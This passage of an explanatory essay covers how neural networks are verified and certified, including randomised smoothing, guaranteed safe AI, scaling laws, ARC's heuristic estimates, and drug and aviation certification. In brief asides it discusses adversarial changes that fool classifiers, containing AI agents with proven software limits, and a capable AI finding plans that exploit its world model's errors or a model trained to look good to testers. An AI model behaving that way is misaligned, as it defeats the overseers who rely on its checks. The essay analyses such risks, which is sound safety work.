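A proof can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. The judges counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and 58 of nnenum's as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN once, on a task designed to make counterexamples hard for the usual attacks to find. On the transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, while no other tool proved more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample to ACT's claims, but the organisers of that task had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

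Verifiers usually model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each step, and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the machine that runs the network. The verifier Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges that the verifier's results were therefore not fully guaranteed.

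### Randomised smoothing

Exact verifiers have to follow every layer of a network, which is impractical for most large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that uses only the network's outputs. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

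Take the simplest case, with two possible labels. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the more common label. Then no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses the normal curve Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

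To prove this, Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier an attacker could fool most easily. Suppose we know only that a share p of the noisy copies get the label "dog", and the attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The classifier that suffers most is one with a flat boundary between "dog" and the other label, at right angles to the attacker's direction. Its share of "dog" answers falls from p to

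Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other classifier with the same p does at least as well. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to a network of any size. With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels.

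With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.003, or three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. Individual values can change more if fewer of them change. For example, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of about 80 levels in each of ten values, or about 8 levels in each of a thousand.

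Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the right label and keep it under every change up to a given radius. In the original ImageNet results, it fell quickly as the radius grew.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise. Later researchers reduced this problem by removing noise from the copies before classifying them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, followed by an ordinary classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as a single classifier. The method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to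 71%, although neither model was trained for this purpose.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the cleaner misjudges the noise at larger radii and produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. The paper retrains the classifier to handle them. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies smoothing to image encoders, which many products share. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports higher certified accuracy than the standard method, at nearly ten times the speed.

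Speed matters because nobody can compute p exactly, and estimating it takes many runs of the classifier. For ImageNet, researchers have typically used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. If all of them get the same label, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.8σ. At 10,000 copies per picture, Google Photos would need 60 trillion runs a day to certify 6 billion daily uploads. Because each picture takes so many runs, researchers test on small samples. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 ImageNet pictures, so its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

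Each certificate can also be wrong if the sample was misleading by chance. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this risk at under 0.1% in most work and calls even that too high for security-critical uses. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a bug or rounding can also make an exact verifier wrong. But an attacker who can choose among millions of certified pictures might find some whose certificates are wrong.

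A more basic limit is that the certificate shows only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a portrait of a Black man as "gorilla", the same theorem proves that this label is robust.

### The specification problem

People wanted Google Photos never to label a photograph of a person as an ape. Neither method can prove this, because the proof would need a formal definition of the allowed inputs, and nobody has a formula that picks out the photographs of people from all the possible arrangements of 150,528 colour values. The condition on the output is easy to write down, since the score for "gorilla" only has to stay below the threshold. A formula for the inputs would already be a perfect detector of people, so anyone who had one would hardly need the network.

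Verification works best where inputs are physical quantities that engineers already reason about. In ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" can be written as a few inequalities. Another VNN-COMP task uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Collins Aerospace, which made the task, could ask whether the estimate always moves in the right direction when a reading changes. Seven tools answered all 62 questions.

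For pictures, researchers settle for proofs about small changes to an already labelled picture. These proofs cover almost no new photographs. If two pictures of the same person differ by 10 grey levels at a typical colour value, the distance between them is about 15, or 13 times the radius in the example above. A company could therefore certify every photograph in its training set and still have no guarantee for the next one a user takes.

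One way around this is to use a generative model to define the inputs. In a VNN-COMP task from Stony Brook University, one network generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first. Of 21 such claims, α,β-CROWN proved eight and refuted 12. A similar task joins a picture generator to the controller of a taxiing aircraft, and α,β-CROWN and eight other tools each settled all 60 claims.

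A photo company could do the same with a generator of pictures of people and try to prove that none of the generated pictures gets the label "gorilla". The theorem would cover infinitely many pictures, but it would apply to actual photographs only if the generator could produce something very close to each of them, and nobody knows how to prove that. If the generator learned from a collection with few pictures of dark-skinned people in poor light, the proof would leave out the people most at risk of being mislabeled.

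Researchers can sometimes avoid learned generators by computing the images from measured geometry. MetaRoom, another task in the competition, does this for small camera movements in a room, using a detailed three-dimensional scan. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the results are far from covering everything a camera might see in the room.

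Developers can also learn the specification from examples. safeNLP, the chatbot-screening task in the table, is meant to prove that a filter recognises a question, such as whether the user is talking to a robot, however the user words it. Researchers generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. These are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. A proof for the whole box may also miss rewordings that nobody generated, because they can fall outside it.

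For photographs, the equivalent would be to train a separate network to detect people and require that no picture it recognises as a person gets the label "gorilla". This specification is exact, but it doesn't cover people the detector misses. It is also easier to enforce than to prove about the labeller, because a few lines of code can hide the label whenever the detector's score is high, and a programmer can verify those lines without knowing anything about either network.

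Proofs about the software around a network are generally much easier than proofs about the network. The blocklist is the simplest case. A more ambitious case is containing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions on a computer. A proof that the surrounding software lets an agent contact only certain addresses would hold whatever the agent tried to do, as long as the hardware works as its makers describe. It would not show whether the agent's permitted actions are good.

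### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply such evidence themselves, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

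A VNN-COMP task on power grids works roughly like this on a small scale. A network predicts how much power each generator should produce to meet demand. The equations of alternating current serve as the world model, and the specification limits how far the prediction may violate the rules on power balance, voltage and the capacity of lines and generators. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 questions, 62 of them with proofs. Even for this task, its makers acknowledge that the changes in demand they consider don't exactly match physical laws.

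The largest public effort in this direction is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, initially led by Dalrymple. One part of the programme was for building tools to write world models and check proofs, and another was for developing AI that could use them. In November 2025, the programme cancelled the selection of a team for the AI part just before it was due to choose one. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway.

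A result from VNN-COMP lends this some support. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, answered 3,108 questions with no penalties. Its makers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. One of them had been building verifiers for years, so the result doesn't show that a novice could have done it.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme and wrote the second version of its thesis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 update put more weight on the tools and on applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct, including software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android phones. The long-term goal still includes control systems for tasks such as balancing the energy grid. Starting with software is sensible because computers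 follow exact rules that people designed, so the world model is largely written already.

The main criticism of the wider plan is that nobody can validate a world model of anything much more complicated. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that guarantees about the physical world would at best concern rough approximations over short periods. For example, a proof that an AI system won't help cause an epidemic would need a model of human biology and behaviour far beyond any that exists. Another VNN-COMP task has the same problem on a smaller scale. It has 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and the two best tools proved stability in 68 and found counterexamples in the other 12. But the drone in these questions is a neural network trained to imitate the real drone's motion, and the proofs don't cover any difference between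 the two.

Even a computer can behave differently from the model of it used in a proof. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of memory so often that electrical interference changes data stored next to them. Software with a correct proof can fail this way because the proof assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

Supporters reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can include uncertainty, for example by allowing the wind to take any speed within a range, so that the proof holds for every speed in that range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats the quality of a world model as a matter of degree. The system can also compare what happens with what the model predicted and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two differ. They add that all engineering relies on models nobody has proved, and that critics can at least see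 which assumptions to challenge when a model is explicit.

These replies work well for a power grid or a drone, where engineers have long experience of how the models fail and a backup has time to take over. They are weaker for a very capable system with a wide choice of actions. Such a system searches for plans that score well under its world model, and some of the top-scoring plans may be ones the model is wrong about, much as an attacker's search finds the rare changes that fool a classifier. Monitoring helps only if the model's error shows up before the harm is done. The critics therefore seem right about guarantees for AI in general, but their argument does little to undermine the narrower projects that ARIA now funds.

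### What undecidability rules out

A different objection is that such proofs are mathematically impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a given program would ever print the word "gorilla". We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops without printing anything if the answer is yes, and prints the word if the answer is no. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument to conclude that no procedure could reliably contain every possible superintelligent machine.

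The result is correct, but it applies only to checkers that must give the right answer for every program. It doesn't cover an ordinary image classifier, because the classifier labels each picture in a fixed number of steps. A verifier can always settle a question about a ReLU network eventually, though it might take too long to be practical. The result does cover an agent that writes and runs its own programs with no limit on time or memory, so no general method can predict everything such agents might do.

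Engineers avoid this problem by letting the checker answer "not proved" and refusing to run any program it can't prove safe. This rejects some safe programs, but the checker no longer has to decide every case. Designers can also write programs that are easy to prove safe. For example, a loop that counts down from 100 obviously stops, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

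The same approach works for neural networks. One method limits how fast a network's output can change, and *LipNeXt* extends it to networks with a billion weights. A designer can build every layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs. Each label's score then can't change by more than the picture does. If "dog" leads the next label by 0.8, no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer, because each score would move by less than 0.4. Certifying a picture takes one run of the network and one subtraction, compared with 10,000 runs for smoothing. The restriction rules out many networks that ordinary training might have found, so designers have to work hard to keep accuracy up.

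## The search for predictive laws of deep learning

A proof about a network covers only the inputs somebody has specified. Physicists often accept less certainty in exchange for wider coverage. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and engineers rely on it within its tested range. Some researchers are looking for similar laws of neural networks, which would also hold for networks nobody has built yet.

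### Neural scaling laws

The best-known candidate is the neural scaling law. Within one family of designs, a network's average loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training data or the computing they spend on it. A common form is

L(C) = c + a C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing, L is the loss, and c is a floor that no amount of computing removes. Developers find the constants by measurement. Suppose they train three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and get losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. The first tenfold increase reduced the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. If every further increase helps half as much as the one before, the loss will be 1.95 at 1,000 units and 1.825 at 10,000, and it will never fall below 1.7. In practice they train more than three models and choose the constants that fit best, because each measurement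 is slightly noisy.

Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss by fitting this formula to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. The actual loss was very close to the prediction, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report.

A well-known failure concerned how to divide the computing between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran more experiments and fitted

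L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training, which gives a loss of 1.99. The team used about the same computing to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

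Hoffmann's team attributed the mistake partly to the learning rate, which Kaplan's team hadn't adjusted to the length of each run. The earlier curves described one training recipe and changed when the recipe improved. The new constants weren't reliable either, since Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce them in 2024 from data recovered from the Hoffmann paper's charts.

A scaling law is a measured regularity, like the tendency of precision to rise with the threshold. Simon, Kunin and colleagues acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that nobody can yet reliably calculate a scaling law's exponent b from the data and the model's design before training.

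The law also predicts only the average loss. A classifier's loss on a photograph is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the right label. Suppose that one photograph in 100,000 shows a person but the model gives "person" a probability of only 0.00005. The loss on each such photograph is about 10, which adds about 0.0001 to the average. A forecast within 0.01 of the true average would be excellent, but that margin is a hundred times larger than the contribution of these photographs. Such mistakes could become ten times as common without making the forecast look wrong.

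Developers can instead fit a curve to one behaviour, such as the share of portraits that get an animal label. This works only if the small models make the mistake often enough to measure, and the trend may not continue. OpenAI's report gives an example from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Several models had done worse as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A company that extrapolated a falling rate of animal labels could likewise find that the rate rises in a larger model.

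### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that scaling laws are part of an emerging theory. They call this theory learning mechanics because it would describe how weights change during training, much as physics describes how objects move under forces. They give five lines of evidence.

First, researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a network without nonlinear functions such as ReLU learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later. Second, networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth grows to infinity, just as a gas is simpler to describe than a few molecules. Third, some measurements of real networks follow simple laws. Fourth, theorists have begun to explain the settings that engineers choose before training. Fifth, networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, three different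 image generators produced nearly identical pictures when given the same random noise.

A good example of the third kind concerns the curvature of the loss. Take a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops at that value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

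The similarity between networks encourages theorists because one explanation might cover many systems. It also means that a photo company's second model may share the first one's mistakes. But Simon and colleagues say the extent of the similarity isn't fully known and depends on how researchers measure it. D'Amour's 50 copies of ResNet-50 agreed closely on ordinary pictures but differed on pixelated ones.

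### How a learning rate transfers to a wider network

The fourth line of evidence includes the result that has helped engineers most directly. Engineers find the learning rate η by trial and error, which is expensive on a large network. Theorists have found a way to run the trials on a narrow network and use the resulting η on a wide one.

The width n is the number of neurons in a layer. A neuron in the next layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

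z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose every input has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum is only about √n times the size of a typical weight. Engineers therefore start with weights of about 1/√n, which keeps z near 1 at any width.

The changes in training don't cancel this way. Adam, the variant of gradient descent that most developers of large models use, moves each weight by about η per step. For a given picture, these moves tend to push z in the same direction, so together they change it by about nη. With 256 neurons and a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.256. With 4,096 neurons, the same learning rate changes z by about 4.1 in one step, which can make training unstable.

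If the engineers set η = η₀/n, each step changes z by about η₀ at every width. They can find the best η₀ on the narrow network and keep it for the wide one. In this example, the learning rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0000625.

The full method, called maximal update parameterisation, has separate rules for the first and last layers. Greg Yang and colleagues tested it in 2022 on transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the standard settings, but stayed nearly constant under the new ones, as the theory predicted.

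This rule improves on the folklore that François Chollet complained about because it has a derivation and makes a testable prediction. Somebody still has to find η₀ by trial and error. The mathematics strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The rule would make a photo labeller cheaper to train, but it wouldn't show which mistakes the trained model will make.

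### What an average-case theory can offer safety

Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will give AI safety work a rigorous foundation. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter. Their most concrete proposal is to use the theory to support mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal features and mechanisms behind a trained network's behaviour. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, and the theory could show when this is true.

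However, they say the research they describe favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". That is a sensible way to build a science, but safety often depends on rare cases. They also concede that learning mechanics by itself will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Both limits apply to the gorilla label, a rare error that was harmful because of what it meant.

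One of the laws they describe is that, late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to gather the training images of each class tightly around one point, with these points equally far apart. In this idealised case, "gorilla" is as far from "person" as from "teapot". The law describes the network's geometry accurately but gives no reason to expect the network to confuse one pair of classes more often than another.

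They also answer several objections. One is that able people have searched for decades without finding a theory. They reply that the field has only recently had so many successful systems to measure, that it has attracted people from other sciences, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. Another objection is that today's language models are far too complicated to explain from first principles. They agree that this will take a long time but argue, rightly, it seems, that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, and they cite the learning-rate rule as evidence.

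They are less convincing on the objection that we need a theory of data instead. They say we need both, and list what form a theory of natural data would take as an open question. For a labeller, this may be most of the problem, because which labels the model confuses depends heavily on what the photographs contain.

In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute goes further and argues that no usable theory of a large network is possible. He says such a theory would be a vast catalogue of facts about billions of weights, and we could get a prediction from it only by running the network. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. We trust a pocket calculator because it follows a short rule, and testing gives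 us confidence in that rule.

The comparison explains why testing gives more assurance about a simple device, but Worden draws too strong a conclusion from it. If testers choose entries from the table at random, they can use the rule of three to bound the share of wrong entries without any theory of where the entries came from. Verifiers have also proved properties of a network with 138 million weights for infinitely many inputs. The gas law predicts the pressure of a gas even though a complete description of the gas would also be a catalogue, in this case of molecules.

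None of these methods predicts how a network will handle a particular unfamiliar input, and Worden's argument is stronger against predictions of that kind. He proposes putting the network inside a simpler system that engineers can understand and that can veto the network's outputs. Google's blocklist is a very small system of this kind. He adds that the outer system would need a model of human society as well as of the physical world. The gorilla label supports this point, since no physical model could show why the label is offensive.

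### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which is about how the amount and content of the data affect the kind of solution a model learns. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can work equally well. As ε shrinks, the share of all possible settings whose loss is within ε of the best falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is lower for solutions that don't need precise weights.

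For example, suppose a model has one weight, w. If its loss is w², the loss is below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If its loss is w⁴, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, ten times as wide, and λ is 1/4.

Watanabe showed that, with n training examples, a Bayesian learner tends to favour the kind of solution that minimises

nL + λ ln n,

where L is its average loss. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. As n increases, the first term grows faster, so the learner can switch quite suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate and complicated one.

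This suggests how a labeller might fail to learn a distinction. Suppose that one solution treats all dark shapes alike, while another can tell badly lit, dark-skinned people from apes but has a λ 15 higher. If such pictures make up one in 10,000 of the training set and the second solution reduces the loss on each by 5, its average advantage is 0.0005. The learner then switches when 0.0005n = 15 ln n, at about 390,000 pictures. If the relevant pictures were one in 1,000, it would switch at about 31,000. In both cases, the learner needs between 30 and 40 of the relevant pictures before it switches, and until then it keeps the cruder solution despite a very low average loss.

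These invented numbers illustrate how the theory could give a reason for the usual explanation of the 2015 error. The formula describes a Bayesian learner with a lot of data, but developers use gradient descent, and researchers are still studying how closely the two match. Simon and colleagues think the researchers who apply this theory to neural networks share the goal of learning mechanics but use different tools. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network, but before release a developer would also need to know which cruder solutions the network might adopt, and the theory doesn't identify them.

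### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tries more directly to predict the behaviour of a particular network. Its heuristic arguments estimate a quantity from the network's weights by assuming that variables are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. The estimate is weaker than a proof, but people can revise it as they learn more about the network.

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain verification gives a simple example. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Suppose x comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and we want to know how often both neurons are positive. Each is positive half the time, so if we know nothing about how they are related, we multiply and get 1/4. We then notice that they receive the same input with opposite signs and can't be positive together, so we revise the estimate to zero. If both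 neurons had a weight of 1, we would have revised it to 1/2.

The advantage over sampling can be very large for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers an alarm that sounds only when three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm sounds with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Testers could estimate the three chances separately with about 3 million samples, but would need about 10¹⁸ to see the alarm sound. However, the estimate is very sensitive to unnoticed connections between the conditions. If the second condition holds half the time when the first does, the true probability is 5 × 10⁻¹³, half a million times higher.

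ARC conjectures that, given a short explanation of a network's structure, an estimate based on that structure can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 on half of its inputs but does so on only 49% of them. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 trials. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must explain it. If only ten of the bits affect the output, for example, a program can find the exact percentage by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

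### Estimates compared with sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this approach on networks with random, untrained weights. Their method starts with the input distribution and calculates the means, variances and covariances of each layer's neurons from those of the previous layer. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order tracked.

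With 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current software some minor operations take up most of the running time.

The researchers also tested their method on rare events by estimating how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than sampling and the other methods tested until the probabilities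 were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

Estimates from weights can beat plain sampling on rare events, but this result applies only to random networks with normally distributed inputs. Some evidence also comes from trained models. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied rare outputs from small language models. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having done so, worked best. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal values came second, and both beat plain sampling. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved on to random networks because the theory was easier to develop there.

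ARC says good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". Training creates structure in the weights, and the estimates go wrong unless somebody finds it. A developer might hide that structure, so ARC plans to watch for it during training instead of searching for it afterwards. In a personal account of ARC's work, one researcher says the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, which seems fair.

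ARC has also set up a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. The second phase uses networks with a depth of 16 and 1,024 neurons per layer, and is open until 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest's forum, reports that two leading entries, with scores better than any published technique could explain, disappeared from the public ranking after a rescoring. When the post was last updated, the organisers had not announced the final results of the first phase.

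### Predicting which labels a model will confuse

Of these approaches, heuristic estimates come closest to predicting a labeller's confusions before release. A simple version needs only the last layer. Let h be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer, and let u and v be the weights that turn it into scores for "gorilla" and "person". The gap between the scores is (u − v)·h. If h has mean m and covariance matrix Σ over photographs of people, the gap has mean and variance

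μ = (u − v)·m,  σ² = (u − v)ᵀ Σ (u − v).

If the gap is roughly normal, "gorilla" outscores "person" with probability Φ(μ/σ). With μ = −5 and σ = 1, this happens about once in 3.5 million photographs. If μ is instead −3 for badly lit photographs of dark-skinned people, it happens about once in 740.

The calculation takes so little compute that Google could have repeated it for all 1.2 million ordered pairs of its original 1,100 labels. People could then have reviewed the most likely confusions and those that would do the most harm. The result would be much less reliable as an exact rate, because real scores may not follow a normal curve five standard deviations from the mean. Tracking higher-order statistics might help, but nobody has shown that it works on a trained image classifier at such low probabilities.

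The developer also has to estimate m and Σ from photographs. The ARC researcher thinks that even someone who distrusts sampled outputs can reasonably learn about inputs by sampling, because training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the outside world that way. The photographs probably weren't selected to mislead the developer, but a collection with almost no badly lit pictures of dark-skinned people would still give the rate of one in 3.5 million and miss the rate of one in 740.

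## What certifiers ask for and accept

Governments have decided for decades whether dangerous products may be sold, and they have often approved one before anyone could explain how it worked. Their requirements show how much theory people have needed in practice before trusting such products.

### Medicines approved without a known mechanism

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the epilepsy drug levetiracetam in 1999 because controlled trials showed that it reduced seizures. Researchers didn't identify the protein it binds to until 2004, and the US label still describes its precise mechanism as unknown. Since 1962, US law has required evidence from well-controlled studies that a medicine works, but not an explanation of why it works.

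With random assignment, a trial can provide evidence that a drug works while relying on little theory. Suppose eight patients join a trial and a lottery picks four of them to get the drug. All four recover, and the other four don't. If the drug did nothing, those four would have recovered anyway, and the lottery happened to pick them all. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so the chance of that is 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. The calculation uses no theory of the drug or the disease. It assumes that the lottery was fair, which the experimenters can ensure. When an AI system is tested on last year's photographs, nobody can ensure that next year's will resemble them.

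Trial results have also contradicted theories. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats often preceded sudden death in heart attack survivors, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats as expected, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

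Drug trial results apply to later patients only if they get the same product. The tablets on sale contain the molecule from the trial, and the maker needs regulators' permission for any important change in how it produces them. Regulators also keep monitoring drugs after approval, because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001, four years after its American approval, when reports linked it to dozens of deaths from muscle breakdown.

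If a developer retrains a photo labeller every few months, a trial of one version is weak evidence about the next. Internet companies can run randomized trials, since they routinely show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, but they would need enormous groups to compare the rates of an error as rare as the gorilla label. They can also monitor for errors, as long as they don't just wait for complaints.

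The FDA has partly solved the problem of updates in medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make to its model and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

### Data and operating limits in aviation

Aviation regulators normally expect engineers to write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and check that their tests exercise all of the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why tracing and coverage checks fail for neural networks. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

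The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it would ask for instead in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. A proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The concept paper is guidance, but EASA already applies its first two issues to certification projects through special conditions.

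A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, is writing a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on aircraft computing hardware, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a way to comply with the European rules. In August 2025 the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and the target is now 31 December 2026, according to the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

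Under EASA's guidance, the applicant first has to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a camera system, these might include brightness, contrast, blur from vibration and weather. Experts review the list of conditions, and the applicant then has to show that the data cover them. One method divides each condition into ranges and counts the examples in every combination. Six conditions with ten ranges each make a million combinations to fill.

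This works less well for images. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background, and that judging whether data are complete usually takes "extensive expert work and expert judgement". The applicant can make this easier by narrowing the domain, for example by excluding snow. The makers of a photo labeller could similarly have it reject dim pictures, but they have generally promised that it will handle whatever people photograph.

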